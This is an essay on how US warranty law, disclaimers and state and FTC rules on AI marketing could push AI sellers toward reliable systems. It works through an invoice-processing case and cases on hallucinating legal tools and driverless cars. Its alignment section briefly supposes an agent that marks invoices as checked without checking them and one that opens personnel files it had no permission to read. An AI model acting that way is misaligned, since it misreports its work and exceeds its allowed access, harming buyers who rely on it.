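# Warranty law as a lever on the reliability of deployed AI systems

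## What a warranty is and how it could affect AI behaviour

A warranty is a legally binding promise about what a product or service is or does. A seller who breaks the promise owes the buyer money, even if the seller was careful. Companies now sell AI systems that read invoices, answer customers and place orders, usually with some claim about how well the systems work. If such a claim counts as a warranty, the seller owes money whenever the system falls short of it, and so has a financial reason to build a system that fails less often. Whether that reason is strong enough to change how anyone builds AI depends on the details of contract law.

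In *Breach of Warranty*, the law professor Jean Fleming Powers (2025) identifies three features of a warranty. It is made in a voluntary exchange, so it is part of a contract. Liability is strict, meaning that the buyer need not prove carelessness or bad intent. And the seller has given a specific assurance about the thing sold, beyond the general promise to perform. A seller who delivers a week late, for example, has broken the contract but not necessarily a warranty. Powers quotes a 1983 decision in which the Utah Supreme Court wrote that a warranty should "relieve the promisee of any duty to ascertain the fact for himself". This matters a good deal for AI, since few buyers can inspect a model and work out how it will behave.

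### Three warranties in the Uniform Commercial Code

Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that nearly all US states have enacted, governs sales of goods and contains three warranties of quality. Whether AI systems count as goods is unsettled, according to Fortnow and Kim's *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*. We will assume for now that they do.

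An express warranty comes from what the seller says or demonstrates. Under New York law, a factual statement, promise, description or sample creates one if it becomes "part of the basis of the bargain" (New York State Senate, *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample*, 2014). The seller need not use the word "warrant" or intend to give a warranty, but mere opinion or praise does not create one.

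The implied warranty of merchantability applies even if the seller never states it. When a merchant sells goods of a kind it regularly deals in, the law adds a promise that the goods will pass without objection in the trade and be fit for their ordinary purposes, as in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Implied warranty*.

Under the text that Open Casebook reprints, an implied warranty of fitness arises when the seller has reason to know the buyer's particular purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment. *Product Liability and Warranty*, a textbook chapter from Boise State University, gives the example of a customer who tells a hardware clerk that rain is coming and that the paint must dry overnight. If the clerk hands over paint that takes two days to dry, the shop has broken its warranty, even if the paint is otherwise good.

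### A claim, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a software company sells a wholesaler a system that reads and pays suppliers' invoices for $60,000. The contract includes the sentence "The system processes 99% of invoices correctly". The wholesaler receives 10,000 invoices a month, so the promise allows about 100 mistakes a month.

The wholesaler's claim depends first on whether the promise of "99%" counts as a warranty. Courts are more likely to find a warranty in a specific, measurable statement, as Boise State University notes, and "99%" is both. "Remarkably accurate" would probably not have supported a claim. The wholesaler doesn't have to show that the figure persuaded it to buy. According to the drafters' official comments, which the Hawaii State Legislature publishes with its code, a factual statement made during bargaining normally becomes part of the deal, and anyone who claims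 it didn't needs clear proof.

To establish breach, the wholesaler checks a random sample of 2,000 invoices after three months and finds 80 mistakes, an error rate of 4%. The margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the gap between that rate and the promised 1%. One badly misread invoice would have proved very little, because a 99% promise allows for some mistakes. The buyer therefore has to measure the error rate, and once it has accepted the goods, it also has the burden of proving breach. Under the official comments to the merchantability section, on the D.C. Council's site, evidence of the seller's care in making the goods is relevant to whether it broke the warranty. The software company could use its test records to show that the system reached 99%, but careful testing would not excuse a system that did not.

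The wholesaler must then notify the seller. Under the Hawaii State Legislature's *Effect of acceptance; notice of breach; burden of establishing breach after acceptance*, a buyer who fails to do so within a reasonable time loses every remedy. An email complaining of the error rate and calling it a breach should be enough; it need not threaten a lawsuit or list every objection. But that time starts when the buyer discovered the breach *or should have discovered it*, so a business that never samples its AI system's work could lose its remedies before it notices the errors. A separate four-year limit on lawsuits generally starts at delivery, whether or not the buyer has noticed the breach.

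The wholesaler must show that the breach caused its loss. The software company would have a defence if it could show that the errors began when the wholesaler switched to a cheaper scanner. Causation is easier to prove here because the system pays invoices itself. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, points out that it is harder to prove when a system only recommends an action, because someone else then has to act on the advice. The wholesaler will also struggle to recover later losses if it learns of the 4% error rate and lets the system go on paying invoices unchecked.

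Last come damages. The basic measure, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Buyer's damages for breach in regard to accepted goods*, is the value the goods would have had as warranted minus the value they actually had at acceptance. Suppose a 96% system is worth only $35,000, because a clerk must check its output from then on. That gives $25,000. The wholesaler can add consequential damages, meaning losses that follow from the failure. In the three months before anyone knew to check, the system made about 900 more mistakes than the promise allowed. At an average of $50 each in overpayments that the wholesaler could not get back, they cost $45,000:

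($60,000 − $35,000) + (900 × $50) = $70,000

The total is more than the price of the system. Nobody can say which 900 of the 1,200 mistakes were the excess ones, so a court would have to estimate. The drafters allowed for this in their comments on consequential damages, also published by the D.C. Council, where they rejected any demand for near-mathematical precision. They also made the seller liable for losses from needs it had reason to know about when it made the contract, even if it did its honest best. A company that sells invoice software has reason to know that its customers will pay the amounts the software shows. The two sums must not cover the same loss twice, because the aim is to leave the buyer "in as good a position as if the other party had fully performed", according to the text at Justia's *Remedies to be liberally administered* (2013).

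### How negligence and product liability differ

The wholesaler could also try two claims in tort, the part of the law that deals with injuries outside contract. Negligence requires the claimant to show that the seller owed it a duty of care and breached that duty through carelessness, and that the breach caused an injury. If the software company tested its system as well as any competent firm would have, it wins, and the wholesaler is left with a 96% system. Product liability covers dangerous defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings, so it doesn't fit an invoice system that overpays suppliers but puts nobody in danger.

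| | Warranty | Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the court | Did the thing match what the seller promised, or what the seller sold it for? | Was the seller careless? | Was the product dangerously defective? |
| Is care a defence? | No | Yes | Not for manufacturing defects; design claims turn partly on reasonable alternatives |
| Usual losses | Lost value, repair costs, lost profits | Injury, damage to other property | Injury, damage to other property |
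| Usual claimant | A party to the contract | Anyone to whom the seller owed care | Anyone the product injured |

Software may not qualify as a product. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) cites a 2023 California ruling that social media platforms are not "products" under products liability law, although the judge let negligence claims proceed. In March 2026, a jury found Instagram and YouTube negligent in a case over social media addiction.

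The sharpest difference concerns purely financial loss, and two older cases about machinery explain it. In the California Supreme Court's *Seely v. White Motor Co* (1965), a haulier bought a truck that bounced violently, and eleven months of attempted repairs did not fix it. The buyer recovered $11,659.44 already paid towards the price and $9,240.40 in lost profits. The court upheld both sums only because the manufacturer had warranted the truck "free from defects in material and workmanship". Had the manufacturer sold the truck "as is", the court wrote, it would have owed nothing for the damage to the business. The buyer also claimed $5,466.09 for repairs after the truck overturned, but did not recover it because he had not proved that the bouncing caused the accident.

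The truck's next owner drove it 82,000 miles with no unusual trouble. Chief Justice Traynor thought the second business probably made different demands on it. By his reasoning, a manufacturer can meet one standard of safety for everybody, but there is no standard for how well a product must perform in a particular business until somebody promises one. Similarly, an AI model that reads one firm's typed invoices almost perfectly may do badly with another firm's handwritten ones, and it is hard to call the model "defective" without knowing what the seller sold it to do.

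The U.S. Supreme Court took the same line in a larger dispute, *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc.* (1986). Turbines on supertankers had failed, damaging only the turbines, and the companies chartering the ships sought more than $8 million for repairs and lost income. The justices held unanimously that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no tort duty to prevent a product from injuring itself. They reasoned that businesses can insure against such losses and bargain over who bears them, and that tort claims would have no obvious stopping point, since firms that subchartered the ships and then the charterers' customers could sue next. A successful warranty claim would have covered both the repairs and the lost profits.

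The charterers got neither. An earlier version of their lawsuit included warranty claims, but they dropped these after the turbine maker argued that the claims were too late. They had also taken the ships "as is". *East River* is a maritime law decision that adopted an approach close to *Seely*. Most state courts already followed that approach, but a minority had let buyers recover purely financial losses in tort. For most commercial buyers, though, a warranty is the main route to compensation when an AI system causes them only financial loss, and they can lose it through delay or through their own contracts.

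### Who promises what to whom

The hypothetical software company probably pays a developer, the company that trained the model and offers it to others, rather than training its own. That would make the software company a deployer, a business that uses an AI system in its own work or in a product for customers. The wholesaler is the user. A supplier that goes unpaid because the system misread its invoice is an outsider, with no contract about the system with either the software company or the developer.

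Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, asks whether developers and deployers should be liable in tort when AI causes harm. A warranty claim depends first on who made a promise to whom. Many such claims require privity, a direct contract between the claimant and the seller, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted that courts still generally enforced this requirement for financial losses between businesses. One exception is *Seely*, where the buyer could claim against the truck's maker, even though a dealer had sold the truck, because the maker's printed warranty was in the purchase order.

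So the wholesaler would normally sue the software company, which would then turn to the developer if the developer had given it a warranty. Under Article 2, the software company can send the developer written notice of the lawsuit and invite it to defend. If the software company states the consequence of declining in the notice and the developer still declines, the first court's findings on facts common to both cases will bind the developer in the second. This helps only if the promises in the two contracts match. A deployer that promises its customers 99% but buys a model with no promise at all must cover any shortfall itself, and the only pressure on the developer comes from the deployer's complaints and the risk of losing its business.

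Warranty law is harder to apply to an unpaid supplier. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, in The ALI Adviser, proposes basing product liability on a "tort warranty" that does not depend on privity.

### Reliability and alignment

Reliability is how consistently a system does its task under the conditions in which it is used. Alignment is how far a system pursues what its developer and users intend and stays within the limits they set. A system that reads a smudged 3 as an 8 has a reliability problem. A system that marks invoices as checked without checking them, because that clears the queue faster, has an alignment problem and probably a reliability problem too.

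Alignment problems and accuracy problems often overlap. Fortnow and Kim class made-up answers as an alignment challenge, but an invented invoice total would also count as an error under a promise of 99% accuracy. The cases where the two don't overlap matter more. An AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions with little or no human review of each step, might open personnel files it had no permission to read and still process every invoice correctly. The accuracy promise would be kept, so an express warranty would cover this behaviour only if the seller had also promised limits, for instance that the system opens only the folders the buyer has approved. Warranty law therefore bears on alignment only to the extent that someone has promised good behaviour or a court finds that the law implies such a promise.

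### From a promise to an engineering decision

Fortnow and Kim observe that liability decides who pays for harm and may also affect how much care companies take. For a warranty to have that second effect on an AI developer, five things have to be true:

1. A promise exists, either in the seller's own statements or because the law supplies one.
2. The promise survives the contract's fine print, where sellers can disclaim warranties and cap what they owe.
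3. The buyer can prove the breach, which in the invoice case took a sample of 2,000.
4. The payment is large enough to matter to the company that makes it.
5. The developer can reduce the payment by better engineering.

If any condition fails, the incentive weakens or disappears. The last condition is less certain than it looks, because the company has cheaper options than improving its system. The software company could spend a year raising its system from 96% to 99%, or it could delete the number from next year's contract.

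## How a company's statements about its AI become binding promises

If a company removes an accuracy figure from next year's contract, customers who bought this year may still hold the company to that figure. Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs express warranties, that depends on whether the figure became "part of the basis of the bargain".

Courts have argued for decades about the phrase "basis of the bargain." Under the statute that preceded the UCC, a buyer had to show reliance on the seller's statement. The UCC's drafters dropped that requirement, and reliance is not essential according to the case notes that the Hawaii State Legislature prints beside its code. Some courts still require it, or at least ask whether the buyer saw the statement before paying. A cautious buyer of AI should therefore save a dated copy of the product page, because the seller may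 well have rewritten it by the time anyone sues.

The rules on timing are more generous to buyers. According to Dinsmore's *UCC Article 2 Express Warranties (OH)* (2017), a practice note for Ohio lawyers, a seller's words or conduct may count as an express warranty even after the deal has closed. If the wholesaler asks during installation whether the invoice system handles credit notes, and the seller's engineer says yes, that answer may bind the seller. This rule could matter more for AI companies than for truck sellers, because AI companies keep writing to their customers long after signing, in release notes and emails about new versions.

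Demonstrations can bind a seller too. LexPlug's *Muther-Ballenger v. Griffin Electronic Consultants, Inc* summarises a case where the seller of a scanner had shown the buyer a sample scan. The appeals court refused to decide the case for the seller without a trial, because a jury could find that the sample scan and the seller's remarks before the sale had created a warranty. Similarly, if a vendor shows a prospect ten invoices that its system read perfectly, the buyer could fairly take this to mean that the system does about that well on invoices of that kind, though not that it will read every invoice perfectly. The vendor can protect itself by demonstrating on typical documents or by disclosing that it picked the ten cleanest.

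### Fact and sales talk

A seller's praise or opinion creates no warranty, but a statement of fact can create one. In *Royal Business Machines v. Lorraine Corp.* (1980), a federal appeals court applied this distinction to a seller's claims about office copiers. The claim that the machines were of high quality was opinion. Three other claims could be warranties: that maintenance would cost no more than half a cent a copy, that the seller had tested the machines extensively, and that they could not cause fires. The court asked whether the seller was asserting a fact the buyer did not know or giving a judgment the buyer could form just as well alone.

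Under these general principles, five claims about AI would probably fare as follows, though a court could disagree about the third.

| Claim | Likely treatment | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| "Our most capable model" | Sales talk | Nothing, unless the seller names a measure of capability |
| "Like having an expert bookkeeper on staff" | Sales talk | Nothing, since nobody can say how good the expert is |
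| "Trained to be safe and accurate" | Borderline: a fact about training, with no promised result | Evidence that the company did not train the model for those things |
| "Every citation links to a real case" | Warranty | One invented case |
| "99% accurate on invoices" | Warranty | An error rate reliably above 1% |

A seller can accidentally turn a vague claim into one specific enough for a court to test. In *Shamoon v. GM*, investors sued General Motors and its driverless-car company Cruise after a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Executives had described the cars both as "fully driverless" and as having "Level 4 autonomy". *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) explains that, in the judge's view, investors would have understood "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. But "Level 4" has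 a published definition from an engineering standards body. The court could compare the cars with that definition, and in March 2025 it let that part of the case proceed. *Shamoon* is a securities case and no court has to follow it on warranties, but its reasoning applies easily to them. For example, "our most capable model" means little on its own, but adding "with a score of 94% on" a named benchmark makes it a factual claim.

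The third row matters most for alignment, because developers often describe what they have trained a model to do but rarely say what it will do. Even if a buyer proves that the model behaved unsafely, that doesn't prove the developer failed to train it for safety. A promise about training is easier to keep than a promise about results. It is also harder for the buyer to test, because the buyer can't see the training.

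### Disclaimers and entire-agreement clauses

Most software contracts disclaim all warranties, "express or implied", but these disclaimers have little effect on an express warranty. Under section 2-316(1) of the UCC, courts must read the promise and the disclaimer as consistent wherever that is reasonable. Where it isn't, the promise prevails (*Sales and Leases Outline*). Nobody can reasonably reconcile "99% accurate on invoices" with "the seller makes no promises about accuracy", so the accuracy promise remains binding.

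The drafters wrote in the official comments (D.C. Council, 1963) that express warranties rest on the "dickered" terms, meaning those the parties actually haggled over, and that a disclaimer in a printed form is "repugnant" to those terms. A seller therefore cannot describe a product to make a sale and then disclaim that description in small print.

LexisNexis' *Drafting Landmines*, a guide for contract drafters, recounts a case about the food company SunOpta, which had described its sunflower kernels in a document with nutritional data and a flavour profile. SunOpta argued that the description had no legal effect because the same document said that it implied and intended no warranty. The court rejected the argument. A narrower disclaimer would have had a better chance. For example, if an AI company says that its 99% figure applies to typed invoices but not to handwritten ones, a court can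 give effect to both the figure and the limit.

An entire-agreement clause protects sellers better than a disclaimer does. Contracts between businesses often include this clause, which says that the written document contains everything the parties agreed. Section 2-316(1) is subject to the parol evidence rule in section 2-202. Under that rule, if the parties meant their document to be the complete and final statement of the deal, a court will not add terms from earlier conversations, emails or brochures. Nowka (2015) notes that section 2-316(1) "can work both sides of the issue" because the buyer cites it to defeat the disclaimer and the seller cites it to bring in the parol evidence rule.

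In the invoice case, the outcome depends heavily on where the figure appeared. Section 1's wholesaler had "99%" in the contract itself, so neither a disclaimer nor an entire-agreement clause would have helped the seller much. Suppose instead that the figure appeared only on the seller's website and in a salesperson's email in May, and that the contract signed in June contained a general disclaimer and an entire-agreement clause but no number. The disclaimer alone would probably fail. But the entire-agreement clause can keep the May email out of the contract, so the court may never compare the promise with the disclaimer.

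The buyer has some ways around this, two of which appear in the scanner case. The disclaimer was in a "Service Agreement", separate from the sales "Quotation", and the court left open whether the two documents formed one contract or two. The court also held that the parol evidence rule did not bar assurances the seller gave after the sale, since the rule concerns what came before the final document. A buyer can also allege fraud, but must prove that the seller knew the statement was false or made it recklessly. The easiest remedy is to copy the number into the contract before signing, which a large company with lawyers will do but a small firm that clicks "I agree" cannot.

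### The legal research argument

In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, removed a court-appointed lawyer from a defendant's appeal and refused to pay him after he admitted that the AI research tool CoCounsel had made up quotations and misdescribed cases. Thomson Reuters, which sells CoCounsel, was not a party to the case. *When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) argues that it should have been. The paper's main proposal is about product liability, but it also argues that Thomson Reuters's marketing about reliability created an express warranty, and that section 2-316(1) prevents the disclaimers in the company's terms of service from cancelling that warranty.

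They also point to "documented hallucination rates", meaning how often an AI system makes things up. In the best-known measurement, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 legal questions to several research tools in 2024. A LexisNexis tool hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and a Thomson Reuters tool on about 33%. Those figures are now old, and the Thomson Reuters tool was part of Westlaw, not CoCounsel, so a lawyer suing over CoCounsel in 2026 would need new tests.

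The Stanford study also shows how much the exact words of a promise matter. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a real source that did not support it. A tool could link every citation to a genuine case, as advertised, and still hallucinate on a sixth of the questions. A customer who read the slogan quickly would have expected more than LexisNexis promised.

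The warranty argument has merit, but disclaimers are a bigger obstacle than it assumes. Section 2-316(1) defeats a general disclaimer but not an entire-agreement clause, which can exclude earlier statements such as marketing. The lawyer would also have to find a specific claim among the general assurances of reliability, and a court might treat a subscription to an online tool as a service outside Article 2. His own failure to check the quotations would also bear on causation. The defendant, who lost his lawyer mid-appeal, had no contract with Thomson Reuters. Austin Litle and colleagues predict a verdict against a vendor within five years, most likely on their product liability theory.

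### Cases about deception

Contract terms are a much smaller obstacle to claims of deceptive marketing. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals an AI system for summarising patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals had used the system. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, the kind of number that would make a strong warranty. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals.

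Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertised such figures in future, it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or have an independent auditor check them. The original claim depended heavily on the definition of "severe", because a company that decides for itself which errors are severe can produce nearly any rate it likes. The rate was also very hard to support, because to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, a company would need to check roughly 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

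No court ruled on whether the rate was false, and the settlement did not refund any hospital. Pieces had to explain its numbers but could keep selling the same system, so the settlement put little pressure on it to improve the engineering. It may still have helped later buyers, who can ask how the rate is defined and write that definition into their contracts.

Buyers in a class action over Tesla's driver-assistance software allege that Tesla misled them by saying that its cars had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving, and by suggesting that it would soon demonstrate a drive across the United States without anyone touching the controls. In May 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed negligence and fraud claims to continue. In August 2025 she certified a class action for California buyers who bought the Full Self-Driving package between October 2016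 and May 2017, and for those who bought it from then until July 2024 and had opted out of arbitration. Certification lets the buyers sue together but does not decide whether Tesla misled them.

Tesla objected that the buyers had not all seen the same statements. That objection might have worked for most carmakers, but Tesla sells directly to customers and does little conventional advertising, so the judge thought it reasonable to infer that people who paid for the package had seen the claims on Tesla's website and in its other communications. AI developers sell in much the same way. If other courts agree with her, customers of a company with one website and one sign-up page will find it easier to show that they all received the same message. The arbitration limit, however, excludes many later buyers who accepted Tesla's standard terms.

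### System cards and model specifications

Besides slogans, developers publish system cards, which report a model's tested abilities, failures and risks, and model specifications, which set out how they intend their models to behave. It is uncertain whether a buyer can treat either document as a promise, and each raises different difficulties.

A system card looks a bit like a technical specification, which the UCC's drafters accepted as a form of description. If it reports that a model resisted 98% of attempts to trick it into leaking data, the seller has made a statement of fact about its product, but only about how it performed on a test. If the developer ran the test and got 98%, the statement is true even if the model leaks constantly in the buyer's office. The buyer has a better claim if the figure was wrong, or if the developer later switched to a different version without updating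 the card. System cards also list weaknesses, and a buyer who learns that a model sometimes ignores instructions can hardly say that the seller promised it never would.

A model specification describes aims. A developer that writes "we want the model to ask before deleting files" has probably promised only that it wants this behavior, and perhaps that it trained for it. "The model asks before deleting files" is much closer to a warranty, so a developer's lawyers will prefer the first wording. Either way, the buyer must still show that the document was part of the bargain, which is easy if the contract refers to it by name and hard if it was only published online.

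Other public pledges have the same weakness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined eight commitments on safety, security and public trust that 16 AI companies had made to the US government. The wording was so vague that the researchers had to break it into 30 yes-or-no questions to score the companies. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The scores reflect what companies had published by the end of 2024, so a company may have scored low only because it didn't publish its work. A judge asked to enforce such a pledge would face the same vagueness, and a buyer would also have to overcome the fact that the companies made it to the White House rather than to buyers.

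### The FTC's proposal

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, proposed using Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices, to hold AI companies to their stated aims. The proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), follows a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the agency to address state laws that require companies to change what their models say.

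In the FTC's view, AI companies have told consumers in their marketing, directly and by implication, that their systems try to give the best output possible within the limits of technology and resources. Consumers therefore expect this, and a company that secretly designs its system to pursue something else is likely to deceive them. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) quotes the agency's description of the offence as steering outputs "toward unexpected objectives" and away from the ones that users chose or could reasonably expect.

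The proposal does not cover ordinary hallucinations. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the FTC is targeting deliberate design decisions, and wrong answers caused by technical limits are not a problem on their own. A company can also pursue other objectives if it discloses them prominently enough to change what users expect, but a line in the terms of service is not enough.

Under this theory, the FTC would pursue a company that intended its system to do something users didn't know about, but would ignore ordinary mistakes. This is nearly the reverse of an accuracy warranty, under which a seller that promised 99% accuracy must pay when its system makes too many mistakes, even if nobody intended them. The FTC's theory partly addresses alignment. An obvious target would be a shopping assistant that secretly favours products that earn its maker a commission. But because the theory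 depends on the company's intent, it would not cover a model that picks up an unwanted goal by accident in training, which is the problem most alignment research addresses.

Most of the FTC's examples are political. They include a company that trains its model to correct "historical injustices" in a factual answer, and one that alters outputs to avoid liability under Colorado's AI law, which covers discriminatory outcomes. The agency adds that complying with a state law is not a defence, and that federal law overrides any state law that requires deception.

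Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), want the FTC to withdraw the proposal, mainly on free speech grounds. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law also calls for withdrawal in its *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026). The digital rights groups argue that a model has no neutral state for a company to depart from, because every stage of training involves human choices. They also object to the remedy, arguing that a company that makes a false claim should normally stop making it, whereas the proposal would require the company to rebuild its product to match the FTC's reading of its advertising or publish a disclaimer. Finally, they point out that companies promise different things. In the marketing the FTC quotes, xAI sells its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic describes Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate,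 and secure".

Bilal Sayyed, a former FTC official, makes the objection most relevant to warranties. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, says that the agency "converts taglines into binding warranties of objective-neutrality". The comment appears on the website of the think tank TechFreedom, but Sayyed wrote it in a personal capacity. "Like an expert in your pocket" is sales talk, and the FTC offers no surveys showing that consumers read it as a promise about training objectives. The agency's main evidence is that users accept more than 90% of AI answers without checking them. That may show that people rely on the answers, but it is weak evidence of what they think the company trained the model to do.

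Sayyed also objects that the FTC exempts refusals made for cybersecurity, even though a user whose request runs into an undisclosed safety rule is equally steered away from their goal. He would limit the theory to things anyone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it was supposed to. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a small experiment. Its lawyers asked three leading chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century and got three different lists. No list was wrong, but none could serve as the "best output" for judging the others. ZwillGen would rather the FTC ask what a company has claimed and whether it has evidence for the claim.

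The critics are right about the slogans, and the narrower rule that several of them prefer already exists. The FTC has brought cases over specific claims about an AI writing detector's accuracy, a "robot lawyer" and a weapons scanner. FTC staff have also told companies that sell access to their models that they must keep their commitments wherever they make them, including in promotional material, though that guidance was about customers' data. The proposal would add liability for hidden objectives where the company has made no specific claim, but the evidence about what consumers expect in those cases is limited.

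At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's statement as a proposal, published on 7 July, with a comment period that closed on 31 July and no effective date. A final version would explain how the agency interprets existing law without creating any new legal duty, and a court could interpret that law differently. Buyers cannot sue under Section 5, but many states have similar consumer laws that let them sue, and courts there often look to the FTC's interpretation.

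### False statements under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Two states have statutes that prohibit some false statements about AI. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not misstate whether they are following it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

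SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Under warranty law, a seller that honestly and reasonably believed its 99% figure is still liable if the figure turns out to be wrong. SB 53 also concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as, roughly, the risk that a model helps cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A false claim about invoices would fall far short of that. Only the attorney general can enforce the penalties, so a customer who bought a model because of a false safety claim gets nothing from them directly.

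New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As Pao and colleagues describe the amended law, developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework and, by the time they deploy a model, a transparency report, which can be a system card. They must also send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The law expressly forbids materially false or misleading statements in what they send to the regulator.

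Both statutes may make a warranty easier to prove, though neither creates one. In the Cruise case, the company had publicly suggested that its car stopped on impact, while its reports to regulators had to describe what happened. The court compared the two accounts and found that they differed enough for the investors' claims to proceed. A customer's lawyer could make the same comparison between a developer's system card and its sales material, provided the contract allows the sales material to be considered.

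### The incentive to say less

All these rules make a company liable for what it has said, so it can reduce its risk by saying less or by being vaguer, and lawyers advise this. Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, recommend "plain, nontechnical language" in public statements because courts are less likely to measure it against a standard. They tell companies to watch for words such as "all" and "every", and note that courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery. This advice is sensible for a client, but it means that buyers may learn less about a model as liability for statements grows. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, similarly warns in response to the FTC's proposal that too broad a view of deception may lead AI companies to give consumers less information.

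A company can sometimes save money by deleting an accuracy figure instead of improving its system to meet it. Suppose the invoice company expects five customers to bring successful claims of $70,000 each, the sum from section 1, for a total of $350,000. It could prevent the claims by spending $300,000 to raise the system's accuracy to 99%. It could also prevent them by deleting the figure, but it would then lose sales worth $40,000 each in profit. The two options cost the same at seven and a half lost sales, so the company deletes the figure if it expects to lose five sales ($200,000) and fixes the system if it expects to lose ten ($400,000). In this example, whether the company improves the system depends less on the size of the damages than on how much customers care about the promise.

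The first reply to the objection is that customers do care. The economist Sanford Grossman argued in 1981 that a seller of good products will say they are good if buyers can verify the claim or hold the seller to it. Buyers then assume that the remaining sellers are worse, so the best of those also has a reason to disclose its quality, and this repeats until only the worst seller stays silent. On this view, liability for false statements helps honest sellers because it makes their claims believable.

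The argument depends on buyers noticing when a seller is silent and drawing the right conclusion. A bank choosing between two invoice systems may do that, since it can ask both sellers for an error rate and refuse to sign without one. Somebody choosing a chatbot at home probably won't. Companies do compete in their marketing to consumers, as the digital rights groups say, but they can do so with vague claims. The quoted examples, "truth-seeking" and "safe, accurate, and secure", are mostly language that a court would have trouble enforcing.

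AI companies can also make precise claims in one place and cautious ones in another. ICLE collects warnings from their terms, including OpenAI's statement that outputs "may not always be accurate" and Anthropic's instruction in its consumer terms not to rely on outputs without confirming them independently. If the contract also has an entire-agreement clause, a seller can attract business customers with an impressive number on its website without having to pay if the number proves wrong. The seller loses no sales by leaving the number out of the contract unless the buyer asks for it in writing. This practice is probably a bigger obstacle to express warranties than silence about performance.

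Statutes can also stop companies from protecting themselves by saying nothing. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require transparency reports, with penalties for lying in them, and another California law requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. xAI tried to block the training data law. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case went on, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality and reliability. xAI has appealed.

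A developer can still write an uninformative report. These laws also require disclosure about catastrophic risks and training data, while a wholesaler wants to know how often the system misreads an invoice. Mandatory disclosure therefore answers the objection for the largest risks from the largest developers. For everyday reliability, it is mainly up to buyers to insist on a figure and get it into the contract. Buyers who don't are left with the implied warranties, which attach to a sale of goods even if the seller has said nothing about quality. A seller who wants to avoid these warranties has to disclaim them.

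## What the law promises on the seller's behalf

Sellers usually disclaim the implied warranties of merchantability and fitness. If a seller hasn't disclaimed them, a buyer who got no specific promise may still have a claim.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-314* contains six tests of merchantability. The three that matter most for AI are acceptance in the trade, fitness for ordinary purposes, and a match with any promises on the container or label. The rest cover packaging, bulk goods such as grain, and even quality between units. The test of even quality probably wouldn't help a buyer whose chatbot answers the same question differently on two tries, because the company sold the software, and every copy is the same.

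Suppose for now that three AI systems count as goods: a general-purpose chatbot, a coding agent that writes and edits software largely on its own, and a medical scribe that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Each of these invented failures would give the buyer a plausible claim.

| | Objection in the trade | Unfit for ordinary purposes | Doesn't match the label |
|---|---|---|---|
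| Chatbot | Invents sources far more often than its rivals | Loses track of the subject within a few messages | Packaging promises that it deletes chats after 30 days, but it keeps them |
| Coding agent | Breaks working code far more often than its rivals | Regularly deletes files unrelated to the task | Packaging promises that it asks before running commands, but it doesn't |
| Medical scribe | Omits prescribed drugs far more often than its rivals | Notes need so much correction that doctors would be quicker writing their own | Packaging promises notes in Spanish, but it writes only English |

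### The standard of the trade

Goods must be about as good as what the trade normally accepts under the same description, according to the official comments on the D.C. Council's site, so the buyer compares the product with its rivals. Suppose four popular AI scribes make a serious mistake in two or three of every 100 notes, and a fifth makes one in nine of every 100. The fifth is probably unmerchantable. A scribe that makes a serious mistake in three of every 100 notes meets the standard, even if the doctors using it would prefer none.

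The standard depends partly on how the goods are described and priced. According to the drafters, second-hand goods need only be as good as that description implies. A company that sells a model as a "research preview" could argue that the same applies to its label. Where the intended quality is in doubt, the drafters considered the price an "excellent index" of what the seller owes, so a hospital that pays $200,000 a year for an AI scribe can expect more than a doctor who pays $10 a month for one.

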